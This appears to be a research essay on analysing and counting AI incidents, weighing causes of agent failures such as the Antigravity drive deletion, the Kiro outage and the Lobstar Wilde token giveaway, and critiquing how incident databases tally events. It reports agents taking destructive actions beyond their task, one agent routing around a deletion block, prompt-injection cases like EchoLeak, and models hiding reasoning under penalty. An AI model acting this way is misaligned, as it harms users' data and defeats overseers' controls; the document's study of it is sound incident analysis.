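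The paper treats the cognitive error as a result of the other two groups, though the error tends to get the attention because it comes closest to the harm. For example, an agent that forgets an instruction has made a cognitive error, but it may have forgotten because the scaffolding dropped the instruction from its memory. In that case, a better model in the same scaffolding might have failed too.

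### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also lists the records that would show which factors were at work:

- **Activity logs:** the system prompt, the user's prompts, the outside content that the agent read, its reasoning traces, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding, all with timestamps.
- **System documentation and access:** the exact model version, a log of recent changes and, for serious cases, enough access to run the event again under the same conditions.
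- **Tool information:** what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, what state the tool was in before and after, and any errors.

Public databases hold almost none of this information. They can usually report what the agent did, but only the logs would show whether it had read a warning first, and only repeated runs would show how often it makes the same mistake. The developer holds most of these records, but the user may be the only one who knows which permissions the agent had.

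The records may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing. A user who discovers a missing folder after six weeks may be too late to get the records. Reporting laws could give regulators access to some of this evidence, but only if it was kept.

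### Deliberate and accidental harm

Even without logs, one can often tell whether somebody meant to do harm. CSET divides its six mechanisms of harm mainly by this intent.

| Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer built the system to do harm | AI failure: the system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output |
| Misuse: a user turns the system to harm against the developer's wishes | Failure of human oversight: the people supervising the system do not catch or correct a problem |
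| Attack: an outsider compromises the system | Integration harm: the system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has deployed it |

In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, CSET linked 89 to AI failure. One incident can have several of the six mechanisms, and their totals add up to more than 200, so AI failure was not necessarily the only cause of all 89. In another 48 cases, CSET could not tell harm by design from misuse, since outsiders rarely know which model a wrongdoer used or who built it.

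CSET acknowledges that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. When a case is borderline and there is no evidence either way, it assumes the harm was unintentional. That seems fair to the people involved, but it means the unintentional category includes some cases where a company ignored an obvious danger.

### Antigravity and the D: drive

The photographer who asked Google's Antigravity to clear a project's cache in November 2025 lost the contents of a whole drive. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. In Windows, `/s` removes a folder with everything inside it and `/q` turns off the request for confirmation, so the error was in the path, `d:\`, which should have pointed to a project folder. The user said that attempts to recover the files largely failed.

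A clearer instruction might have helped a little. If the user had typed the full path of the cache folder, the agent could have copied it, though it might still have shortened the path by mistake. The request was ordinary and, according to the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), the user was not a developer, so it would be unreasonable to expect much more precision.

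Different permissions would almost certainly have saved the drive, because an agent confined to the project folder could not have deleted anything outside it, even if it had made the same mistake. The role of the approval settings is less clear. The OECD's entry describes the agent as "bypassing safeguards", whereas TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* attributes the loss to Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval. If Turbo mode was on, the agent had no approval step to bypass. In that case, the user had accepted some risk, and Google had chosen to offer the setting to people who may not be able to read a Windows command. Even with approval switched on, this user might have accepted the command.

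It is harder to say what a different model would have done. Many models would probably have found the right folder, and so might this one on a second attempt. Another user reported in *CRITICAL BUG*, a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, that an Antigravity agent had wiped an entire C: drive. This second report makes it less likely that the first incident was a pure fluke, but without knowing how many cleanup tasks went well, we can infer little about how often the agent fails this way.

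### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, is about which of several factors should be called the cause of an outage. In December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and the change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

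Amazon published a reply that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, could have led to the same issue with any developer tool or manual action. The company also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

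| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What took the service down | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | An interruption that "stemmed from a misconfigured role" |
| Why it was possible | Kiro had the engineer's permissions and needed no second approval | The engineer's permissions were too broad; by default Kiro asks before acting |
| Was it an AI incident? | Yes, and one of at least two | No, and the claim of a second AWS outage is "entirely false" |

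These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each gives a different but-for cause and neither denies the other's. Amazon points to the overly broad permissions, and the press account points to Kiro's deletion of the environment. Amazon also argues that the same thing *could* have happened with another tool, but the database's editors ask whether it probably *would* have happened. Gizmodo similarly replies that a person could have made this error, but an AI agent did. Unless the engineer was about to delete the environment by hand, Kiro passes the editors' test, even if Amazon is right that the permissions mattered most.

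After the outage, Amazon required peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder suggests that this casts some doubt on the claim of simple user error. But the new requirement is weak evidence against that claim, because a second reviewer can catch human mistakes as well as an agent's.

Of the three changes, narrower permissions would most clearly have prevented the outage, and a second approval might have. The effect of a different instruction is unknown because neither account includes the engineer's request. A more cautious model might have repaired the environment or stopped to ask. Amazon has said it saw no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. This claim about rates could well be true, but the company's statement gives no figures that outsiders could use to check it.

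The OECD monitor's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), attributes the harm directly to the system's malfunction. Its summary also says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", which fits badly with the press account, in which engineers had let it make changes. A reader who filtered the monitor for malfunctions would find Kiro, but would see Amazon's explanation only in the summary.

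A company's own attribution can also change before outsiders see it. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents about later incidents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that the company's systems had allowed to spread. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting a mistake or protecting a product. Either way, a coder who saw only the final document would have recorded no AI factor.

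### Lobstar Wilde and the crypto treasury

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger on X all 52 million of its tokens in a cryptocurrency, about 5% of the total supply. Its owner, Nik Pash, had given it a wallet with $50,000 and told it to turn the money into $1 million, according to ForkLog. Other strangers had then created the cryptocurrency in the agent's name and given the agent a large share. The agent sent the tokens after the stranger on X wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, or a little over $300, for treatment.

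Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the loss at about $270,000 and describe the agent as "social-engineered", meaning that someone manipulated it by ordinary persuasion rather than by hacking. Other accounts put the main fault elsewhere:

- The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) blames the model's reading of the request.
- BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) blames a decimal error in the agent's software framework, which turned about 52,000 tokens into 52 million.
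- Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, blames lost memory. After a session reset, the agent no longer knew about the tokens it had received as a gift. It bought about $300 worth for the stranger, checked its balance afterwards, took the entire balance for the new purchase and sent it.

Pash's account is the most convincing. It explains why the agent sent everything it had, whereas a slipped decimal point would have matched the full balance only by coincidence. It also puts much of the fault on Pash's setup. SolanaFloor reports that a crash had stopped the system from saving its memory, and that Pash acknowledged having no safeguard against this. If Pash is right, the stranger persuaded the agent to give away $300, and a software fault caused it to send about a thousand times that amount.

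An instruction never to give away more than $500 would probably have failed, because the agent believed it was sending about $300. A wallet that blocked any transfer above $500 would have worked, whatever the agent believed. A better model might have noticed that $300 doesn't buy 5% of a token's supply, or checked the wallet's history, but it would still have had the same gap in its memory. If the stranger had never written, the agent would have kept the tokens that day, but it could have made the same mistake at the next request.

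Sources also disagree about the size of the loss. ForkLog values the tokens at about $250,000 and Pash at $450,000, while BlockEden.xyz estimates that selling them would have brought in closer to $40,000 because there were too few buyers.

In all three cases, tighter permissions are the surest remedy, partly because an agent that cannot delete or pay cannot do either by mistake. This does not mean that permissions are always the real cause, or that the model contributed little. The effect of limiting access is obvious without an experiment, but finding out what another model would have done requires one, and nobody appears to have published one for any of these cases.

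### When an outsider joins the chain

The stranger who wrote to Lobstar Wilde asked for money openly. An attacker can instead hide instructions where an agent will read them, a technique called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* examines the EchoLeak case, in which researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From public information, the paper could determine that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had recognised it as foreign and followed it anyway. These faults have different remedies, and telling them apart requires the model's reasoning traces.

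Outsiders can also tamper with the agent's own software. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that a hacker uploaded code to Amazon's Q Developer, another coding assistant, instructing it to delete data from customers' computers. If an agent carried out such an instruction, the user would have done nothing wrong, and the model might have done exactly what it was told.

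Events are harder to classify when a third party attacks an agent. CSET would class a harmful attack as intentional because the attacker meant it. But the user, deployer and developer all wanted the agent to do something else, so its action was also unintended from their perspective. An analyst of crime and an analyst of agent reliability could both reasonably include the same event, and adding their totals would count it twice.

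### Malfunction or misaligned action

An agent malfunctions when it tries to do what the user wants and fails. Its action is misaligned when it pursues something that the user or developer does not want. Both may cause the same harm, such as a deleted folder, but the remedies differ. Making an agent more skilled should reduce malfunctions but could make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

The best evidence is what the agent did when it met a limit. In one case from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, an agent recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and then found another way to delete them, which a simple misreading does not explain. The public accounts of Antigravity, Kiro and Lobstar Wilde describe no such workaround. Shaffer Shane and colleagues still include all three among the harms from scheming-related incidents and call Kiro's deletion "misaligned action", despite their caveat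 about limited capability. Kiro is the most ambiguous of the three. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a normal way to repair one, so Kiro may have been pursuing the right goal with very poor judgement about a live system.

This boundary may move as models improve. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect limited capability to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour. That is reasonable, but it could distort trends. Someone classifying incidents may call it a mistake when a weak model deletes the wrong folder in 2025, but call the same act misaligned when a more capable model does it in 2027. The recorded number of misaligned actions would then rise even if agents behaved as before.

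Agents often apologise when users confront them, and journalists like to quote the apology. Windows Central took its headline, *This is a critical failure on my part*, from Antigravity's. Such statements are weak evidence of cause, because the model writes them after the event, from a conversation that now includes an angry user, and has no reliable record of the computation that led to the command. Training may also push it towards agreement, since users tend to reward agreeable answers, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out. A leading question such as "Why did you ignore me?" encourages a confession even if the agent didn't ignore the user. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, laughed when Pash pointed out the transfer. The difference in tone probably reflects the agents' personas and doesn't help explain either loss.

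An agent's confession is useful where someone can check it. If an agent says it ran a certain command, the log will show whether it did, but its account of a motive is much harder to confirm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a case in which an agent recommended a design with itself at the centre, then "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user challenged it. In their summary, the admission is the main evidence for the motive, so the case seems weak.

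Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because the user's complaint could not have influenced it. It still isn't conclusive, since written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide such behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore advise more caution with incidents that rest mainly on reasoning traces than with those where the agent's actions are visible.

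### Counting contributing factors

Safety investigators don't need to settle these disputes by naming a single culprit. Aviation investigators look for causes at several levels, from an organisation's rules and supervision down to the pilot's error, because each level offers a different way to prevent the next accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* applies the same approach to agents. After the Kiro outage, for example, AWS could narrow permissions and require a second approval, while Kiro's developers could teach it to ask before deleting a live environment. They could make these changes without first agreeing on who was most at fault.

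Courts and insurers have to divide responsibility, and a long list of contributing factors can help a developer obscure its own share. Nearly everything contributes to an event in some sense, including the electricity supply. A sensible list would include only factors that somebody could reasonably have changed and whose removal would probably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Each incident should therefore carry several causal labels. A coder could mark the instruction, permissions, outside content, model, surrounding software, confirmation step and backups each as "contributed", "did not contribute" or "unknown". The coder should also record who made the causal claim, since an owner who blames his own setup deserves more trust than a company that blames its customer or its staff. The factor totals would exceed the number of incidents, as CSET's do. MIT's scheme gives each incident one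 main cause, so Kiro moves from "AI" to "human" if the coder believes Amazon, even without any new evidence about what happened.

Separate labels would also make a rising count easier to interpret. In an invented example, a database has 100 agent incidents in one year and 200 in the next. Model errors contributed to 80 incidents in the first year and 160 in the second, while excessive permissions contributed to 40 and then 160. With a single label for the main cause, a coder might report that incidents caused by AI had doubled. Separate labels show that model errors contributed to the same share of incidents in both years, while the share involving excessive permissions doubled from 40% to 80%. People may have started giving agents more access, or investigators may have started asking about access more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with an unchanged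 tendency to misbehave will do more damage once people give it control of more valuable things.

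## Counts built from news and public documents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) both get most of their events from the press. At the AI Incident Database, people choose the articles and editors check each record, so the count depends on the editors' rules and spare time. AIM's count depends instead on software settings, because language models do almost all of the sorting.

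### How editors arrive at one incident

The AI Incident Database relies on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues found that 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors happen to read an article and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. If a few of the busiest became interested in a new topic, such as rogue coding agents, the number of recorded incidents could rise noticeably without any change in how the agents behave.

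The AI Incident Database gives each incident one numbered record, called an incident ID, however many reports describe it. On its page for agents, the Claude Code espionage campaign has 34 reports and the Antigravity deletion has two. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, downloaded the whole database in August 2024 and got 3,545 reports on 721 incidents, or about five per incident. When a writer says that "reports of AI incidents" have risen, it is therefore worth checking whether they mean reports or incidents, because the number of reports can double when journalists write twice as much about the same events.

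Another rule limits how much repeated failures add to the count. By December 2022 the database had slightly over 400 incidents, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) expected generative models to make the growth curve "vertical", so they introduced the *variant*, a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can file a variant under the known incident instead of opening a new one.

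This rule matters a great deal for agents. Suppose a faulty cleanup routine deletes one user's home directory in March and 500 users' home directories in April. If the editors treat the later cases as variants, the total stays at one. The total is then a better measure of how many *different* ways AI systems have failed than of how often they fail. Atherton and McGregor allow exceptions where merging would hide distinct victims, places or official responses, so repeat failures can still add to the total, but an outsider cannot easily predict which ones will get their own number.

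Campaigns raise the opposite problem, since one operation can have many victims. A single record covers the Claude Code intrusions against roughly 30 targets. Another covers three kinds of misuse that Anthropic had identified: extortion, a North Korean scheme involving IT workers, and the sale of ransomware. But after Anthropic's Claude models reached real companies' systems during security tests, the editors opened three records, one for each model. One of those models had scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets. These choices are all defensible, but they mean that an "incident" can be anything from a brief mistake to large-scale organized crime.

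Version 2 of the editors' guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026, also lets a campaign and an event within it have separate records. Each record must be useful on its own, and the same article may support both. Editors cannot open a record for every post, image or target. Separate records help someone searching for a particular attack, but anyone who adds up the records counts part of the campaign twice.

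The way incidents are dated can create apparent trends. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can. For harm that continues over time, editors use the day it first occurred, and for a bounded series, the earliest event they can identify. They use fallbacks, such as the date of a lawsuit, only when those dates are unavailable. An agent that leaks customer data every week for a year may therefore appear only once, in the first month. The three records of Anthropic's tests are all dated 30 July 2026. Three separate tests are unlikely to have gone wrong on the same day, so this is presumably when Anthropic disclosed them, and the July spike in a chart of incidents would partly reflect when the company published.

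### The AI Incident Database's trend

In January 2026, TIME reported that the database's reports of AI incidents had grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed 2024's total by October. At that rate, the annual total more than doubles in two years.

The incident IDs provide a more recent series, because editors number records in order as they create them.

| When editors added the records | Incident IDs | New IDs | Per month | Source |
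|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 | Atherton |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 | Atherton |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 | Atherton |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 | Atherton |
| August to late November 2026 | 1619 to at least 1817 | at least 199 | about 50 | AI Incident Database |

The pace hardly changed between August 2025 and April 2026, even though agents such as OpenClaw were spreading then. It then rose by roughly 40% and stayed at that level. Without the about 15 records on Kosovo that the editor found by searching older coverage, the pace for May to July would have been about 44 a month.

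This table shows how quickly editors created records, not when the events happened. A steady 35 or so a month could mean that the number of newsworthy incidents was steady, or that editors could process only about 35 a month. The jump in May could likewise reflect more incidents, more submissions or more editing time. The IDs alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Knowing how many submissions were still waiting for review would help more than another year of totals.

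### Counting agents across a change of vocabulary

Readers can find agent incidents by filtering for the tag "AI agent systems", but the results may not be comparable over time. The October 2026 guide expanded the database's vocabulary for agents, coding assistants and AI systems inside companies. Atherton and McGregor reserve the agent tag for systems that carry out consequential, multi-step work through tools, permissions or delegated authority. A system doesn't qualify just because a company calls it "agentic" or because it has access to a tool.

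The guide sets this standard for new records but doesn't require editors to apply it to all the old ones. An editor who corrects a 2024 record for some other reason doesn't have to work out which systems were involved. Editors may add missing tags when the evidence is already clear, or as part of a planned audit. Until someone completes such an audit, part of any growth in tagged incidents could come from better tagging.

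Suppose there were 10 agent incidents in one year, of which editors tagged 5, and 20 in a later year, all of which they tagged. The true number would have doubled, but the tagged number would have quadrupled. The break in the real data may be smaller, because editors have tagged some older records, including the Replit agent's deletion of a customer's live database and the unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator. But readers cannot tell from the tag how many other older records the editors have missed.

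The tag also covers very different events. At least 18 of the records created since the start of August 2026 carry it:

- Eight involve people who used an agent to break into a system, or who exploited one. They include a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the theft of medical records in Argentina.
- Six happened during evaluations by AI companies or the UK's AI Security Institute.
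- The other four are the deletion of Matt Shumer's home directory, an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, a false homicide tip that an Anthropic agent sent to police in Philadelphia, and hidden markers in Claude Code that classified how users connected to it.

A rise in this tag is therefore poor evidence that agents are turning against their users. In most of the eight break-ins, the agent presumably did what the intruder wanted. A researcher could get a better series by ignoring the tags and applying one written definition to the text of every record. Saving a copy of the data would also help, because Atherton and McGregor warn that merging duplicate tags can change a total without any new incidents.

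### How AIM turns news into entries

According to the OECD's description of its method, AIM's software works through the news every day in five steps.

1. **Collection.** Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM receives only events tagged with an AI concept, such as generative AI, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
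2. **Sorting events.** A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. **Sorting articles.** The models do the same with the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an "incident" becomes a hazard. If no article passes, the event drops out.
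4. **Description.** Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their own countries.
5. **Matching.** The software turns the new summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are most similar. o3-mini then decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the total goes up by one.

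OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* lists 15 articles, all about the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of agents that schemed or disobeyed. The model labelled 14 of them incidents, but it found no direct harm in the version by The Cool Down, an environmental news site, and labelled that one a hazard. AIM recorded the entry as an incident because the majority of the articles had that label. If most outlets had written the story as a warning about the future, AIM would have recorded a hazard, though the study would have been the same.

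Seven of the 15 articles on that list come from Greek outlets, so AIM is less confined to English than one might expect. The list also includes Democratic Underground, a political discussion forum, and End Time Headlines, a site about biblical prophecy, although the OECD describes the outlets as reputable. Neither site changed the result here, but one weak source could do so for an event that only two or three outlets cover.

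The most serious weakness is that AIM can count old stories as new incidents. It keeps adding articles to an event for only four days, so later ones can become separate entries. The matching step should catch some of these, but a report on a lawsuit or an anniversary piece can read differently from the first news story. On 2 December 2026, AIM added an incident about Anthropic's use of pirated books to train Claude, with a Croatian novelist among the affected authors. The entry describes a $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic had agreed to more than a year earlier.

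Mengesha and colleagues measured how such duplicates can affect a trend. For their study of chatbots and self-harm, they searched both databases for relevant cases and read the matches.

| Matching records | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, as listed | 8 | 77 | almost tenfold |
| AIM, individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | threefold |
| AI Incident Database, as listed | 2 | 12 | sixfold |
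| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | threefold |

Most of AIM's apparent growth came from repeated coverage and from "composite narratives", articles that discuss a pattern and mention several cases. The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but half of its 2025 matches were safety tests (three) or composites (three). After cleaning, both sources show a threefold rise. This agreement is encouraging, but one or two more cases in 2024 would have removed it.

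Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum count for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents never reach the news. That may be right for the total at any given time, but duplicates can still distort the trend, because their number grows if stories attract more follow-up coverage each year.

### AIM's trend and its changes of method

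According to the OECD, AIM recorded an average of 92 incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about three and a half times as many. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar average for 2025, about 330.

In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to the language models described above to pick out incidents for AIM. The OECD says it is re-annotating the older records with the new method to make the whole series consistent. Until it finishes, a comparison of 2022 with 2025 may mix two definitions in practice, even though the written definition is the same. Re-annotation could raise or lower the older counts, because the new models might find incidents that the earlier method missed or reject old entries.

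The same description gives two different daily averages for the incidents or hazards AIM detects, "around 10" (from about 1,000 AI events a day) in one place and 30 in another. AIM's front page showed about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 19,438 on 27 November, an increase of 2,390 in roughly 72 days, or 33 a day. The average for 2025 was about 11 a day. Both figures are therefore probably right, but for different years, because only one was updated.

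If so, AIM's monthly count has tripled again, from about 330 in 2025 to about 1,000 in the autumn of 2026. Some of the increase could come from duplicates and from older records that the OECD has re-annotated. The OECD may also have changed its method again, since the machine-written explanations on recent entries refer to two categories, "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", that are not in the published method. A separate category for follow-up stories should, if anything, lower the count, but the OECD gives no date for the change, so nobody outside the OECD can correct for it.

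Over the same autumn, AIM's count rose about twenty times as fast as the AI Incident Database's, so the two cannot both be good estimates of the number of harmful events.

### A share of the news

AIM's monthly numbers rose, but the OECD reports on its *AIM* front page that incidents and hazards fell slightly as a share of all AI news. Unlike a raw count, this share accounts for growth in coverage of AI.

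But the share is not an incident rate, because its denominator is the number of news events about AI. These include product launches, company results, speeches and new laws, which are not uses of AI that could go wrong. In an invented example, the press covers 1,000 AI events a day in one year, 10 of them incidents, and 4,000 a day in a later year, 30 of them incidents. The share falls from 1% to 0.75% while the number of incidents triples. The share would be the same whether people's use of AI had doubled in that time, making each use riskier, or grown tenfold, making each use much safer.

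The share of incidents in AI news can also fall because editors lose interest in them. News outlets will report the first time an agent deletes a company's database but may not report the twentieth, so the numerator can shrink even if just as many companies lose their data. A month of extra stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the share, by raising the denominator, and make the technology seem safer.

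An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, applies the same kind of measure to particular topics. It sorts AIM's stories into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and health, and finds that some make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others rise and fall. The paper describes these shares as measures of media attention. They must add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall just because journalists are writing more about deepfakes.

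### What a wider scope adds

AIM's headline total of roughly 19,400 in late November 2026 combines incidents with hazards, and its idea of a hazard is generous. On 27 November the front page had eight entries for that day. Six were hazards:

- a researcher's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2027
- a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs
- warnings about cyberattacks from the Bank of Japan and from Germany's financial regulator
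- the Pentagon's development of vehicles that identify targets automatically
- an AI-generated video in which Iranian state media threatened American companies

The other two were incidents, but each covered many events. One covered more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea, and the other covered more than 2,500 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated political content in Brazil's elections. Each added one to the total, as did a forecast about jobs.

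Editors at the AI Incident Database would exclude nearly all of the six hazards, because Atherton and McGregor rule out forecasts, speculation and general criticism without an event. AIM can also list similar warnings as separate entries. The Swiss regulator and Denmark's central bank issued warnings within a week of the German and Japanese ones, so AIM had four entries about much the same fear.

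Hazards may be a growing part of AIM's total. In August 2024 Ledford found that 25% of its entries carried a "future threat" label. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of 14,530 entries (37%) were hazards, as were 12 of the 17 entries dated 27 November and 2 December 2026. Each share is higher than the last, although the figures come from different versions of the method and two days are a tiny sample. If public figures issue more warnings about AI each year, AIM's combined total will rise even if harm does not. Anyone who cites AIM as evidence of harm should at least leave out the hazards.

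Even then, AIM counts the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of nearly 700 cases as a single incident. It also has separate entries for some of those cases, including the Antigravity deletion, the Kiro outage and the Lobstar Wilde transfer. AIM therefore counts these events twice, while hundreds of others from the study share one entry.

AIM can also label something an incident before any harm has occurred. On 26 November it listed SAP's reported plan to lay off at least 10,000 people as an incident, on the grounds that job losses harm employees. But according to the summary, the company only "is considering" the layoffs. A human editor would probably not have called this an incident until someone had lost a job.

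### Labour incidents in both lists

Ledford's comparison shows how hard it is to get the same answer from both sources, even on a topic that sounds as simple as incidents that affected workers. AIM had 600 in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, with 6,744 news reports attached. Ledford found 57 in the AI Incident Database over its whole history.

Most of this gap comes from how each list was searched and labelled. AIM has an "affected stakeholders" field, which software fills in, and Ledford selected every entry where it included workers. "Workers" could mean people whose jobs AI had changed or engineers under pressure to build AI. Of the selected entries, 35% were marked as future threats. The figure was 70% in arts, entertainment and recreation, and Ledford notes that the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage regardless of how exposed that sector was relative to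 others.

The AI Incident Database had no such field, so Ledford searched the articles for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace" and read the results. The search returned about 126 incidents, of which 57 concerned AI's effects on labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but the term missed the other 51 relevant incidents. Only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were relevant, because that word also appears in stories about consumer settlements.

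Ledford's figures for AIM predate the change of method in November 2024, so the exact gap may be different now. Searching is still difficult, including for agent incidents. A search for "agent" returns stories about estate agents and secret agents, and misses those where journalists call the software a "bot", a "coding tool" or just "AI". Because "agent" only recently became a popular term, such a search would also find a larger share of newer incidents than of older ones, so the count would rise even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

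Differences in how articles frame an incident add to the problem. When Amazon's recruiting software turned out to rank women lower, some articles attributed this to biased data, while others presented the software as better than human judgement. A classifier that relies on the articles reflects these differences. Ledford found that labour was often a background theme, so whether an incident counted as a labour incident could depend on one of many articles.

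### Sorting the AI Incident Database by machine

MIT's AI Incident Tracker combines the two approaches. It takes its records from the AI Incident Database, where people choose the incidents, and uses a language model to classify each one under five sets of categories. This helps with studying trends because, when a new tag is adopted, the model can apply the same instructions to all 1,800 records in a day, which would be hard for editors to do.

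TIME's breakdown uses categories that match MIT's. Reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, grew the most, to eight times their 2022 level. Reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots, including cases of apparent psychosis, also rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell. Before 2023, the systems reported most often included self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation. Since then, there have been more incidents linked to deepfake video than to those three combined.

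Misuse, in which the AI system mostly did what somebody wanted, was the fastest-growing part of the database up to 2025. The overall rise of 50% a year therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI systems, including agents, were becoming harder to control.

An incident count also reveals little about scale. TIME's deepfake figures leave out the images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced after an update in late December 2025. By one estimate, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Under the database's rules for campaigns, all of these images could count as one incident or a few, while a single faked video of a politician also counts as one.

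The reliability of the categories depends on the model's accuracy. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers who read the reports independently. It is sensible to compare the experts with each other too, because a model is unlikely to match people more closely than they match one another. Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check on their search tool and found that its answers fell within the range of the human assessors' answers, but they had too few data points to draw firm conclusions.

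Even with good average agreement, classification errors can distort trends. Suppose a model classifies scams correctly 95% of the time but agent incidents only 70% of the time, because it mistakes some of them for ordinary software faults. As agent incidents become more common, the error in their total grows too. MIT warns of misclassification and of sampling bias in voluntary reports. No classifier can correct the sampling bias, because it can only sort the incidents that somebody submitted.

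### Whose incidents reach the news

Both projects acknowledge that press coverage is lopsided. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories. Their reasons include press freedom, access to legal documents and the editors' capacity. AIM does not depend on volunteers' time in the same way, and it covers more languages, but it cannot find events that no newspaper covered, and the OECD accepts that it probably captures only a subset of incidents.

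Mengesha and colleagues describe the kind of incident most likely to be recorded: sudden, dramatic and new, obviously caused by AI, with an articulate English-speaking victim. Many of the best-known agent cases fit this description. The people who lost their files or emails include a start-up founder, an investor and a director at Meta, and they could explain online exactly what the agent had done. If an agent quietly enters the wrong figures in a small firm's accounts, the error is less likely to be recorded, because the owner may blame the bookkeeper and the news won't cover it.

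Agents also attract coverage because they are new, and that coverage may not last. A chart of agent incidents could then rise and fall with public interest, even if the failures continue.

The companies that run AI systems could fill many of these gaps, but they have reasons not to. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years, companies and governments have not shared incident data as the founders had hoped. A written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending, and McGregor expects courts to treat AI products in much the same way. Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

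Litigation may both raise and lower the public count. Each lawsuit produces documents and news stories that can become incident records, but the threat of lawsuits also makes companies more careful about what they write down and publish. If suits against AI companies keep increasing, the databases could gain many contested court cases while companies' own accounts of routine failures become rarer.

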